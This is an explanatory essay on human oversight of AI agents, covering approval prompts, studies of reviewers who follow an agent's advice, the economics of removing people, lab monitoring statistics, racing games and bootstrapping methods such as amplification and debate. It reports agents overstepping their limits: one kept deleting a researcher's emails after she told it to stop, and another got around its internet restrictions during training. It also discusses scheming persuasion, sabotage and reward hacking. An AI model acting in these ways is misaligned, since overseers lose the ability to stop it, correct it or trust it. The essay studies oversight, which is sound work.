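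Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop"). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same figures less favourably, as a large increase in freedom with only slightly more intervention. The figures don't show what share of dangerous actions people catch, because an interruption may only add a detail the user forgot, and nobody counted the dangerous actions that went ahead. Users who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

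Watching an agent helps only if the person can act in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command can delete a folder in one second. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

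Some users have removed approval prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The 13.6% catch rate applies only to actions that still trigger a prompt.

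### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which is about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the machine does it properly. But people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person loses attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. The operator also loses skill when she no longer does the work, but she needs that skill when the machine fails.

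Bainbridge observed that operators can't check each of a computer's decisions if it decides faster, or uses more information, than they can follow. They can only judge at a more general level whether the results seem acceptable. This supports reviewing plans instead of commands, but it also means operators will miss faults that aren't visible at that level.

Concern about dangerous actions doesn't seem to be enough to make people review them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers, most of whom were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and leaked secrets. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review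 more often than the others for six of the seven types of action.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% approved some actions this way, compared with 43% of other developers. People who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't itself make people careless. All these answers are self-reported.

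### Reviewers outside software

A survey by Michael and Roesner, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that commercial agents often make users choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions they can't inspect. Yan tested whether people would do better by writing their own rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

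One group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
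| AI model refers some actions to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

These people stopped a far larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. More than a third of the actions in the simulation were out of bounds, so participants had frequent reason to refuse. The sessions were also short, and each prompt described the consequences in plain language. But not every overreaching action is harmful. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

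The AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the eleven actions that the tasks required. The participants were worse than the model at catching overreaching actions, but they kept the agent useful by letting it take required ones.

The group with rules did worst because most of its rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them as prompts. The "never" rules automatically blocked 31 overreaching actions. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to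 how many overreaching actions people stop.

### When experts take an agent's advice

Many decisions have no clearly wrong answer to catch, and the worry in those cases is that the person may only be repeating the AI's choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

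Fifty analysts used Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme for farms was working, and then recommended whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices between defensible methods, such as how to measure productivity. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option Claude Code would favour for each choice. Its hidden instructions told it to make an honest case for that option.

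The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result would be the same if the coin decided 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% independently, agreeing with the agent half the time. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already taken a side before the agent argued for one switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

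Few of the analysts seemed to notice. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's effect on their final recommendations was smaller and could be due to chance. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent didn't.

Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't wrong to follow the agent. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and they studied only one task. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Still, a company that relied on these analysts as an independent check on the agent would have had a much weaker check than it thought.

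In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, PYMNTS's *AI and Humans* reports, a person and an AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were clearest in making decisions, and the combinations did better at creating content. Vaccaro and her colleagues also found that working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used older and mostly simpler systems, but if the pattern holds, a person's involvement will improve fewer decisions as AI gets better.

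### When the AI can argue for its proposal

Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command without any argument for running it. An AI that can argue for its actions might get reviewers to approve dangerous ones even more often. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

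The experts in that research competed against the AI, so the research doesn't show how well experts resist persuasion. A reviewer can also check some claims herself, which a donor usually can't do. But the farm analysts were experts, and an agent that argued honestly changed many of their minds. A scheming system could use whichever argument worked, true or false.

Anthropic protects its classifier from this by giving it the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into approving something. When Anthropic also gave it Claude's messages and the results of earlier actions, it did worse on the test of real overreaching actions. A person may need the explanation to understand an unfamiliar plan, but she could look at the action and its likely effects first and write down what she thinks before reading the AI's case.

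### When review works

Human review is most useful when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. An engineer may be no better than a classifier at spotting a dangerous command, but she knows what she meant by "clean up the old servers" and which customer has a product launch in the morning. The approval prompt has to describe the action in a way that lets her use that knowledge. For example, "Delete the March orders, with no backup" would help her more than the command itself.

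A reviewer also needs enough time, and few enough requests, to think about each one. Reducing the number of prompts won't help much by itself, since Yan's participants did no better with ten than with eighteen. Telling the reviewer that an automated check has flagged an action, and why, might help, though a warning on every prompt would soon become routine too. If an action should never be approved, a fixed rule is safer than asking the reviewer. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

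For judgement calls, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest asking for the expert's opinion before the agent gives its own, or having the agent argue for both options. An expert who has already given an answer can at least notice when she changes it.

Finally, the engineer has to refuse a dangerous action before it does harm. In its February study, Anthropic used Claude's own ratings to estimate that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. Many reversible actions can still add up to serious damage. But at that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would take about eight that an engineer needs to read beforehand. She could spend several minutes on each, and her employer could occasionally add a fake one to test whether she stops it.

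## Can people keep their place as AI becomes faster and cheaper?

Reading eight actions a day would take the engineer less than an hour. But if the agent has to wait for her, the company loses the work it could have done in that time, and the faster the agent is, the more work is lost. A company could therefore drop careful review even after finding that it catches dangerous actions, especially if a rival has already dropped it.

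### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that only give advice will lose ground to systems that act. Part of his argument is economic. People mostly want results rather than advice. A driver using Google Maps wants to reach her destination without driving, and a stock tip that is good for a few microseconds expires before anyone can read it. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a firm's trades, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed. Gwern added that trading firms therefore keep few people involved, which makes it hard for anyone to step in when the software goes wrong.

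As the machine improves, the person may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, decided more and more games. People now mainly prepare openings. Vaccaro and her colleagues found a similar pattern across many tasks.

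The rest of Gwern's argument is about how acting helps an AI learn. Suppose an AI has to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a chemical becomes unstable. If someone gives it results from random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand of them. If it can choose each test itself, it can try 500, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests. Some skills are nearly impossible to learn without acting. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so an AI that only studied the collection couldn't learn to grip.

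I think the learning argument is a weaker objection to human approval than the economic one. A chemist could still approve each of the ten tests. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside a calculation, such as which part of a picture to examine closely, and nobody has proposed that people approve those. A system can also learn by acting and then only give advice. But the argument weakens Karnofsky's picture of a tool with no aims, since the best adviser may have learned its skills as an agent.

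Gwern also gave a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose just to answer. He acknowledged that the proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The proof also leaves out the risk of harm, and a hospital that would have to pay for that harm might sensibly prefer a system that can't act.

Anthropic's experience fits the economic argument fairly well. Anthropic reports that the code each engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, when people copied Claude's suggestions by hand. It began to rise in 2025, once Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude began working alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The models were also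 improving, so removing the copying step can't explain the whole increase.

### Firms run by AI

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the economic argument to whole organisations. He imagined a future in which the most powerful AI systems basically do what people intend. Even then, he expected AI to outperform people at nearly every job, which would give owners strong reasons to let it run companies. AI-run companies could be much faster than ones run by people, because AI decides faster and doesn't need the same pay and motivation. He thought the same might be true of armies and governments.

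Schulman proposed a "leash", under which developers would build AI systems that ask a person before taking any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the AI might have to teach her the background and then quiz her. The AI itself would enforce this rule, so the leash would offer little protection against a scheming system.

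He expected heavy pressure to remove the leash because it would slow everything down. A click takes a second, while a lesson with a quiz might take an hour, so the pressure is greatest on the most valuable approvals. A company could drop the lesson, keep the click, and still say it has a human in the loop.

### What a human step costs

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl published the relevant arithmetic in 1967, in a paper about computers with many processors. It applies to any job whose steps have to follow one another. If people keep a share h of the original time and everything else runs s times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

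speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose a company's research project takes 100 hours, 20 of them human work, and AI learns to do the other 80 hours of work ten times faster. The project now takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, so it runs 3.6 times faster. People work as long as before, but their work now takes up 71% of the time. If the company gives half of that work to the AI, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours and runs 5.3 times faster than it did originally. If the AI does all the work, the project takes 10 hours and runs ten times faster. Handing over the last ten hours of human work therefore adds much more speed than handing over the first ten.

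| Share of original time people keep | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Suppose a company automates most of its work but leaves people the steps that took 10% of the time before automation. If AI is ten times faster than people, the company could nearly double its speed by giving AI those steps too. If AI is a hundred times faster, doing so would make the company almost eleven times faster. The company therefore gives up more speed by keeping people as AI gets faster, even if they work just as well and as quickly as before.

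According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Claude now reads every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that share is typical, making Claude ten times faster would shorten a session by only 18%, while removing the waits would shorten it by 80%.

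This doesn't mean that Anthropic would be five times faster without people. An engineer with ten sessions open may be busy with one while the other nine wait, and some of those may be waiting for a new task, not for permission. Human time is also only one of the limits on AI research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times faster to double overall progress. Amdahl's formula gives the same result if three-eighths of the process is something other than labour, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

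A human decision adds relatively little delay when it comes just before something slow. If a training run takes sixty days, a two-day review before it starts adds about 3% to the total time. Some reviews can also happen while other work continues. The pressure to remove people is strongest for small, frequent decisions and weaker for large, rare ones, where mistakes are usually the most dangerous.

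People can also stay involved while research speeds up. METR roughly estimated that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed, but wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, most of the gain came from AI helping researchers. METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further acceleration and saw none, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted that analysis. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the remaining delay comes from people.

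### How far has the handoff gone?

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of the handoff. It was written by researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, and covers separately who does the work, who reviews it and who makes the decisions.

AI does most of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and more than 90% by November. In more than 90% of the company's AI research and development, AI does at least large chunks of each task (AL3 or above). OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures measure the quantity of work, and nobody knows how much research progress a workday of agent effort produces.

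AI also does most of the safety review. Mint reported that the monitor that screens agents' actions at Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach people.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagging rate at one or two records per thousand. From this rate, Pistillo and colleagues estimated that the agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week and that people read about one in every one or two million. They estimated that people read a larger share at OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, based on about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts among tens of millions of records over five months. Many of those alerts came from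 OpenAI's own staff deliberately testing the system, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

The Apollo report's summary claims, based on these estimates, that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. That claim is too broad because the estimates cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers who read Claude's code before accepting it also review agent activity, and nobody has counted how often they do.

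People can also catch serious problems while reading only a tiny share of the records. Suppose that 40 of Anthropic's records in some week show a serious problem. If the automated systems rank all 40 near the top, people will see them all among the 50 cases they review. If the systems miss them, people would probably find none even by reading a thousand times as many records at random. So the share matters less than how well the systems choose cases and how well people judge them. Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the human review step.

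People still set the main research directions, and senior staff still decide whether to release a model. But AI is getting better at the smaller choices that make up research. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which knew how each session ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 51% of the time, and those of the best model from April 2026 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice could be improved, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

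### Does "leads" mean that AI decides?

Pistillo and colleagues note that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. In their summary, they take this to mean that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment. The figure can't support that conclusion, because when Claude "leads" work (level AL4), a person still supervises it and approves the result. If that person gave up the decision entirely, the task would belong at AL5, where Anthropic has placed no work.

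The scale also leaves out some of the decisions that matter most for safety. Epoch AI's list of tasks includes deciding whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A company could hand the monitoring decision to an AI without changing the 26%, or keep it with people even if AI led every task on the list. The body of the Apollo report is more careful than its summary and describes decision-making as the least advanced part of the handoff.

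When AI leads a task, the person no longer makes the small choices along the way, so she knows less about how it reached the result she has to approve. The farm analysts mostly adopted an agent's choices of method even when they worked closely with it. A person who sees only the finished result might be easier to steer, although nobody has tested that.

The average may also hide areas where AI does almost everything. Suppose four lines of research have 25 equally large tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100. AI might lead six or seven tasks in every line, with people closely involved in the rest. Or it might lead all 25 in one line, where people would only make requests and approve results. Anthropic publishes only the total. It also used its own models for the ratings, and acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work.

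Pistillo and colleagues say that companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028. Their definition of the handoff requires AI to have both the ability and the authority to make decisions. A company can build a system capable of approving releases and still require a person to approve them.

### How quickly can people stop an agent?

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped 2.5 hours after the review began. People were on the loop, but nearly 90% of the time between the agent's action and the end of the run passed after the review had started.

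The times don't show what caused the delay. The reviewer may have needed to work out what had happened, find someone with the authority to stop an expensive run, or check that stopping it wouldn't destroy evidence. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 1,800 actions in 2.5 hours. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes, while a rule that reviewers pause a run before investigating might have saved much more.

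Other reviews start much later. Anthropic says its reviewers almost always look at a record within a week of the agent producing it. If an incident produced 5,000 serious flags, people would need about two years to clear them at 50 a week, though the company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

If people respond too slowly, companies could be pushed to let AI handle incidents as well. But letting software stop an agent is safer than letting it approve the agent's actions. If the software pauses an agent by mistake, the company loses some time and a person can restart the agent, whereas wrongly allowing an action may do permanent harm. A company could make stopping automatic and leave restarting to people, as long as false alarms were rare enough that staff didn't start restarting every agent without checking.

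### When is the race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Competition could matter most when developers decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an AI safety event where some people described this choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started, but each developer would be better off starting. Others disagreed, so he wrote down a simple game to see what determines whether the choice is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

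In the game, two players each decide whether to start. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r, which both players suffer equally. If the damage adds up, the results are:

both start: 1 − 2r each

only one starts: 1 − r for the one who starts, −r for the other

neither starts: 0 each

Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r whatever the other player does, so starting is better for her if r is below 1. But if r is above ½, both players are worse off when they both start than when neither does. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if r is between ½ and 1.

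Conitzer also considered the case where the damage isn't cumulative, so one player starting is as dangerous as both starting. This might be because self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does. The table gives his four examples.

| Damage r | Does it add up? | Each player's result if both start | If only one starts (starter, other) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Yes | ½ | ¾, −¼ | Start, and both gain |
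| ¾ | Yes | −½ | ¼, −¾ | Start, although both lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| 1½ | Yes | −2 | −½, −1½ | Don't start |
| 1½ | No | −½ | −½, −1½ | Do what the other player does (Stag Hunt) |

Conitzer illustrates the last case with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if she lived there alone. But if the other tenant is already lighting them, her own candles won't affect whether the house burns down, so she may as well enjoy them. He thinks this is closer to the argument that a company might as well go ahead because its rivals will. He suggests that people could get into this position gradually, by lighting small, safe candles for years until only large ones are on sale.

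The truth is probably between his two versions. Suppose that two programmes together do one and a half times the damage of one. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma if r is between ⅔ and 1, and a Stag Hunt if r is between 1 and 2. If r is above 2, neither player should start a programme, whatever the other does.

The two games call for different remedies. In a Stag Hunt, each player is willing to hold back if she is confident that the other will, so letting them inspect each other's work may be enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, she would gain by starting even then, so an agreement also needs a penalty. With r at ¾, the gain from starting is ¼, so a penalty larger than ¼ would remove the temptation if it were certain to be imposed.

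The players may also disagree about the danger, and one optimist can then be enough to make both start. If the damage isn't cumulative, a player who believes that r is ¼ will start. Her rival may believe that r is 1½, but does better by starting too once the first player has started.

In the basic game, a rival's success affects a player only through the damage it causes. But Anthropic has written that an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead once models help build their successors. Suppose that the damage from each player's start adds up, and that a player who holds back while the other starts loses a further ½ by falling behind. If both start, neither falls behind, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between ½ and 1. When r is between 1 and 1½, neither player had any reason to start in the basic game. With the added loss from falling behind, each does better by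 starting if the other does, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers have sometimes paused work despite the competition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August 2026 in one kind of training for its latest models. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the same month, reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the agent reached the outside chatbot in September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

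These pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent a leading developer from stopping. The two companies' summer pauses came close together, so they don't show how much a developer would lose by stopping alone. They also followed incidents in which agents had broken into or probed other organisations' systems, when continuing would have hurt the companies too. And the companies stopped some training but didn't give the work that AI already does back to people.

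Concern about the pace hasn't clearly slowed it either. METR was still measuring Anthropic's acceleration when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, with Schulman's name listed first. Anthropic has also called for a global system for slowing or pausing development, one that outsiders could verify. That would help most in a Stag Hunt, where developers are willing to stop but don't trust one another to do it.

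### Reliability, liability and customers

The most immediate reason to keep people is that agents still make mistakes. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions, as judged by another Claude model. If a project needed five such sessions in a row, and each had an independent 76% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a quarter of the time. A company that removed people from the project would often lose the time it saved on waiting, because it would have to fix the agents' mistakes. But this reason to keep people is temporary, since the success rate was only 26% six months earlier.

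Liability may last longer as a reason to keep people involved. Gwern lists legal regulation and fear of rare disasters among the things that could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. In the off-switch example, a reviewer who approves every good action and stops half the bad ones prevents 2.5 in harm. The delay she causes takes away 1, so she is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 overall. If the company bears only a fifth of the harm from bad actions, she is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to the company, and it will want to drop her. Making the company pay for all the harm would give it a reason to keep her. But if the law requires only a person's signature, the company can hire someone just to sign.

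Rules can also keep people in jobs long after anyone needs them there. Schulman considered this the most serious flaw in his own proposal. He expected unions and professions to press regulators to stop AI from doing their members' work. His example was New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied to keep them. Inefficient human steps can evidently last for decades, whether or not they improve safety.

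Customers sometimes want approval steps for their own protection. Schulman pointed out that people would want an assistant to ask before it spent their money or gave their password to another site, partly because a fraudulent message might have tricked the assistant. But they don't want to approve everything, and many Claude Code users have turned off most of their approval prompts. Customers also can't ask to approve what they don't see. A bank's customer may insist on approving every new payee without ever learning whether a person approved the last change to the AI that handles her payments.

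## How could a weaker AI be used to build a safer, stronger one?

When people can no longer check everything an AI does, they can get help from a weaker AI. Bootstrapping plans differ mainly in what the weaker AI does, and this determines how much people need to know about that AI before they start.

### Four jobs for the weaker AI

Suppose a company wants to train a successor to the AI that runs its servers. The current AI could do research, such as looking for training methods that make a system report its own mistakes. It could judge the successor's proposed repairs. It could label thousands of example repairs as good or bad for the successor to learn from. Or it could produce something that people can check without trusting the AI, such as a backup program with a mathematical proof that it never deletes the last copy of a file.

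| Job | What must already be true of the weaker AI | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | It can find methods that work, and it doesn't sabotage the work or hold back | Tell good research from bad |
| Judging | It can recognise bad answers from a more capable system, and it reports them | Test it on answers they know are bad |
| Labelling | Its mistakes are few and don't form a pattern that the successor could learn | Check a sample of the labels |
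| Checkable output | It is capable enough to produce the thing | Say exactly what they want, and run a check that the AI can't fool |

A mistake by the weaker AI does more harm in a training label than in a judgement of a single repair. If the weaker AI wrongly passes one repair, the company gets one bad repair, but a successor trained on wrong labels may repeat the mistake everywhere. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, most similar examples still have the right label, and the successor may still learn the right rule. If the wrong labels all mark repairs that delete logs as good, the successor will probably learn that deleting logs is good.

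People can ask for output they can check even from an AI they suspect of scheming. They still have to limit what it can do while it works, because it could produce a correct proof while also causing harm, such as by copying a customer database.

### Approval-directed bootstrapping

One of Christiano's early designs, described in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, has an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur takes whichever action Hugh would rate most highly. An action's rating is what Hugh would say if someone asked him about it instead of letting Arthur take it. Hugh rates only a sample of the actions, and a model learns from those ratings to predict the rest, so Arthur doesn't have to wait for Hugh each time.

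This works best with a very smart overseer, but a person like Hugh can supervise an agent slightly smarter than himself by thinking for a long time, and he can also ask Arthur for help. If Arthur proposes moving a database, for example, Hugh might ask one copy of Arthur what would happen if the move stopped halfway, and another which customers would notice. Hugh oversees those copies in the same way. Their help improves his ratings, which train a better Arthur, which then gives more useful help. In principle, this continues until the available technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limits how capable Arthur becomes.

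In each round, Hugh's ratings have to reflect his own judgment. If the copies steer him towards approving something he would reject if he understood it, the next Arthur learns from the distorted ratings and may steer him further. Hugh also has to understand more when he has more time. An engineer with a week can probably follow a plan that a better engineer made in a day, but a beginner at chess may never see why a grandmaster gave up her queen. The design therefore needs each agent to be only slightly smarter than its overseer.

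### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned a similar idea into a training method:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard for her or the current model and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions, and she combines their answers. This step is amplification.
3. Developers train the model to give the group's final answer directly. This step is often called distillation.
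4. The person uses copies of the improved model on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses "Amp(M)" to mean a person answering questions with the help of model M. In the paper's simplest version of the method, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). They can also have Amp(M) inspect M periodically during training.

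One of the 2018 experiments shows how the cycle builds skill. The model had to learn where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items many times. Anyone can look up the result of a single shuffle. To find the result of two, the group looks up where the item goes after one, then where it goes from there. Once the model has learned to answer two-shuffle questions by itself, the group can answer four-shuffle questions by asking it twice. The next rounds reach 8, 16 and 32 shuffles without anyone giving the model an answer key for the hard questions.

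In an idealised case, the model's ability grows very quickly. Suppose the person consults two copies each time, and each new model imitates the group perfectly. The first model does the work of one person, because she had no useful help. The second does the work of a person with two such helpers, or three people, and the third does the work of seven. After n rounds:

people's work in one model = 2ⁿ − 1

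After ten rounds, the model does the work of 1,023 people, and after twenty, about a million. Real gains would be smaller, but even a 10% improvement would be enough because, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, the group only has to do somewhat better than one copy for the model to have something to learn.

Their example of a realistic task is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting to see which works better would take about ten years. With amplification, a planner could ask copies of the model to compare the designs' costs, usefulness and risks. Each of these questions could be split again, into questions such as how often trains would be late or which neighbourhoods would lose a route. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how much disruption from construction is acceptable. The planner makes those judgements at first, and they hope the model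 will learn to make them as it learns the skills.

Each half of the cycle has to preserve alignment. In amplification, a group of well-behaved copies has to remain well behaved as a whole, even though each copy sees only its own small question. In distillation, the fast model has to do what the group would have done without acquiring new aims. Both steps also have to preserve accuracy. To answer a 32-shuffle question, the group needs two correct 16-shuffle answers in a row. If the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the group succeeds about 98% of the time, and the next model imitates the group imperfectly.

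The model in the experiments learned by imitation. Christiano and colleagues expected that for many important uses, the model would instead be trained to maximise a reward based on the group's judgement. This could bring back reward hacking, because the model might find high-scoring answers that the group would never have given.

The method solved all five toy problems almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. For each problem, it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions in place of a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can divide messy real problems this way.

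### Recursive reward modelling and debate

Recursive reward modelling is one of two related forms of scalable oversight that use AI to help a person judge answers. People rate a system's work, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers use those predictions to train the system. The trained system then helps people rate harder work. For example, an engineer who can't assess a 300-page security review might have one assistant rerun its tests and another look for contradictions. Her ratings of the review are then only as reliable as those assistants, which were trained in the previous round.

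In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which one has won. If a claim rests on ten others, each of which rests on ten more, and each of those on ten facts, the judge doesn't have to check all 1,000 facts. If one is false, the opposing debater can lead her to it in three steps. Debate depends more on the systems' rivalry than on either one's honesty, because it requires a debater that can find the false fact and gains by exposing it.

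Christiano and colleagues thought the main conceptual difference between debate and amplification was who answers the smaller questions. In amplification, independent copies answer them, while in debate a system trying to defend one side does.

### From Agent N to Agent N+1

The plan that people discuss most today isn't tied to one training method. They would have the current system, Agent N, do whatever alignment research its successor, Agent N+1, requires. The plan has roughly four steps:

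1. People satisfy themselves that Agent N isn't scheming, and put it to work on alignment research.
2. People and Agent N use the results to train Agent N+1, which is only a little more capable.
3. Agent N helps test Agent N+1 and prepare an overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the evidence of how likely the new system is to be safe.
4. If the assessment is good enough, Agent N+1 starts work on Agent N+2. If it isn't, people change the training or stop.

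*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes a leading version of this approach, in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research as they improve. The paper warns that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents aren't scheming.

Keeping the gaps small gives Agent N a better chance of understanding the next system, and makes methods that worked on Agent N more likely to work on that system too. But smaller gaps also mean more steps, and each step is another chance to miss something.

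The condition about scheming matters most for the first agent, because if that agent is hiding an objective, it can weaken the research, the tests and the assessment together. The plan therefore depends heavily on people checking the first agent with little AI help they can trust, but this agent is the weakest in the chain and should be the easiest to check.

Leike explained his 2022 proposal in the essay *Alignment MVP*, named after the "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that does its job. The automated researcher he proposed doesn't have to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet. It also doesn't have to tell people everything it knows, as long as it sometimes tells them something useful. So a company could benefit from such a system before trusting it with the company's bank account.

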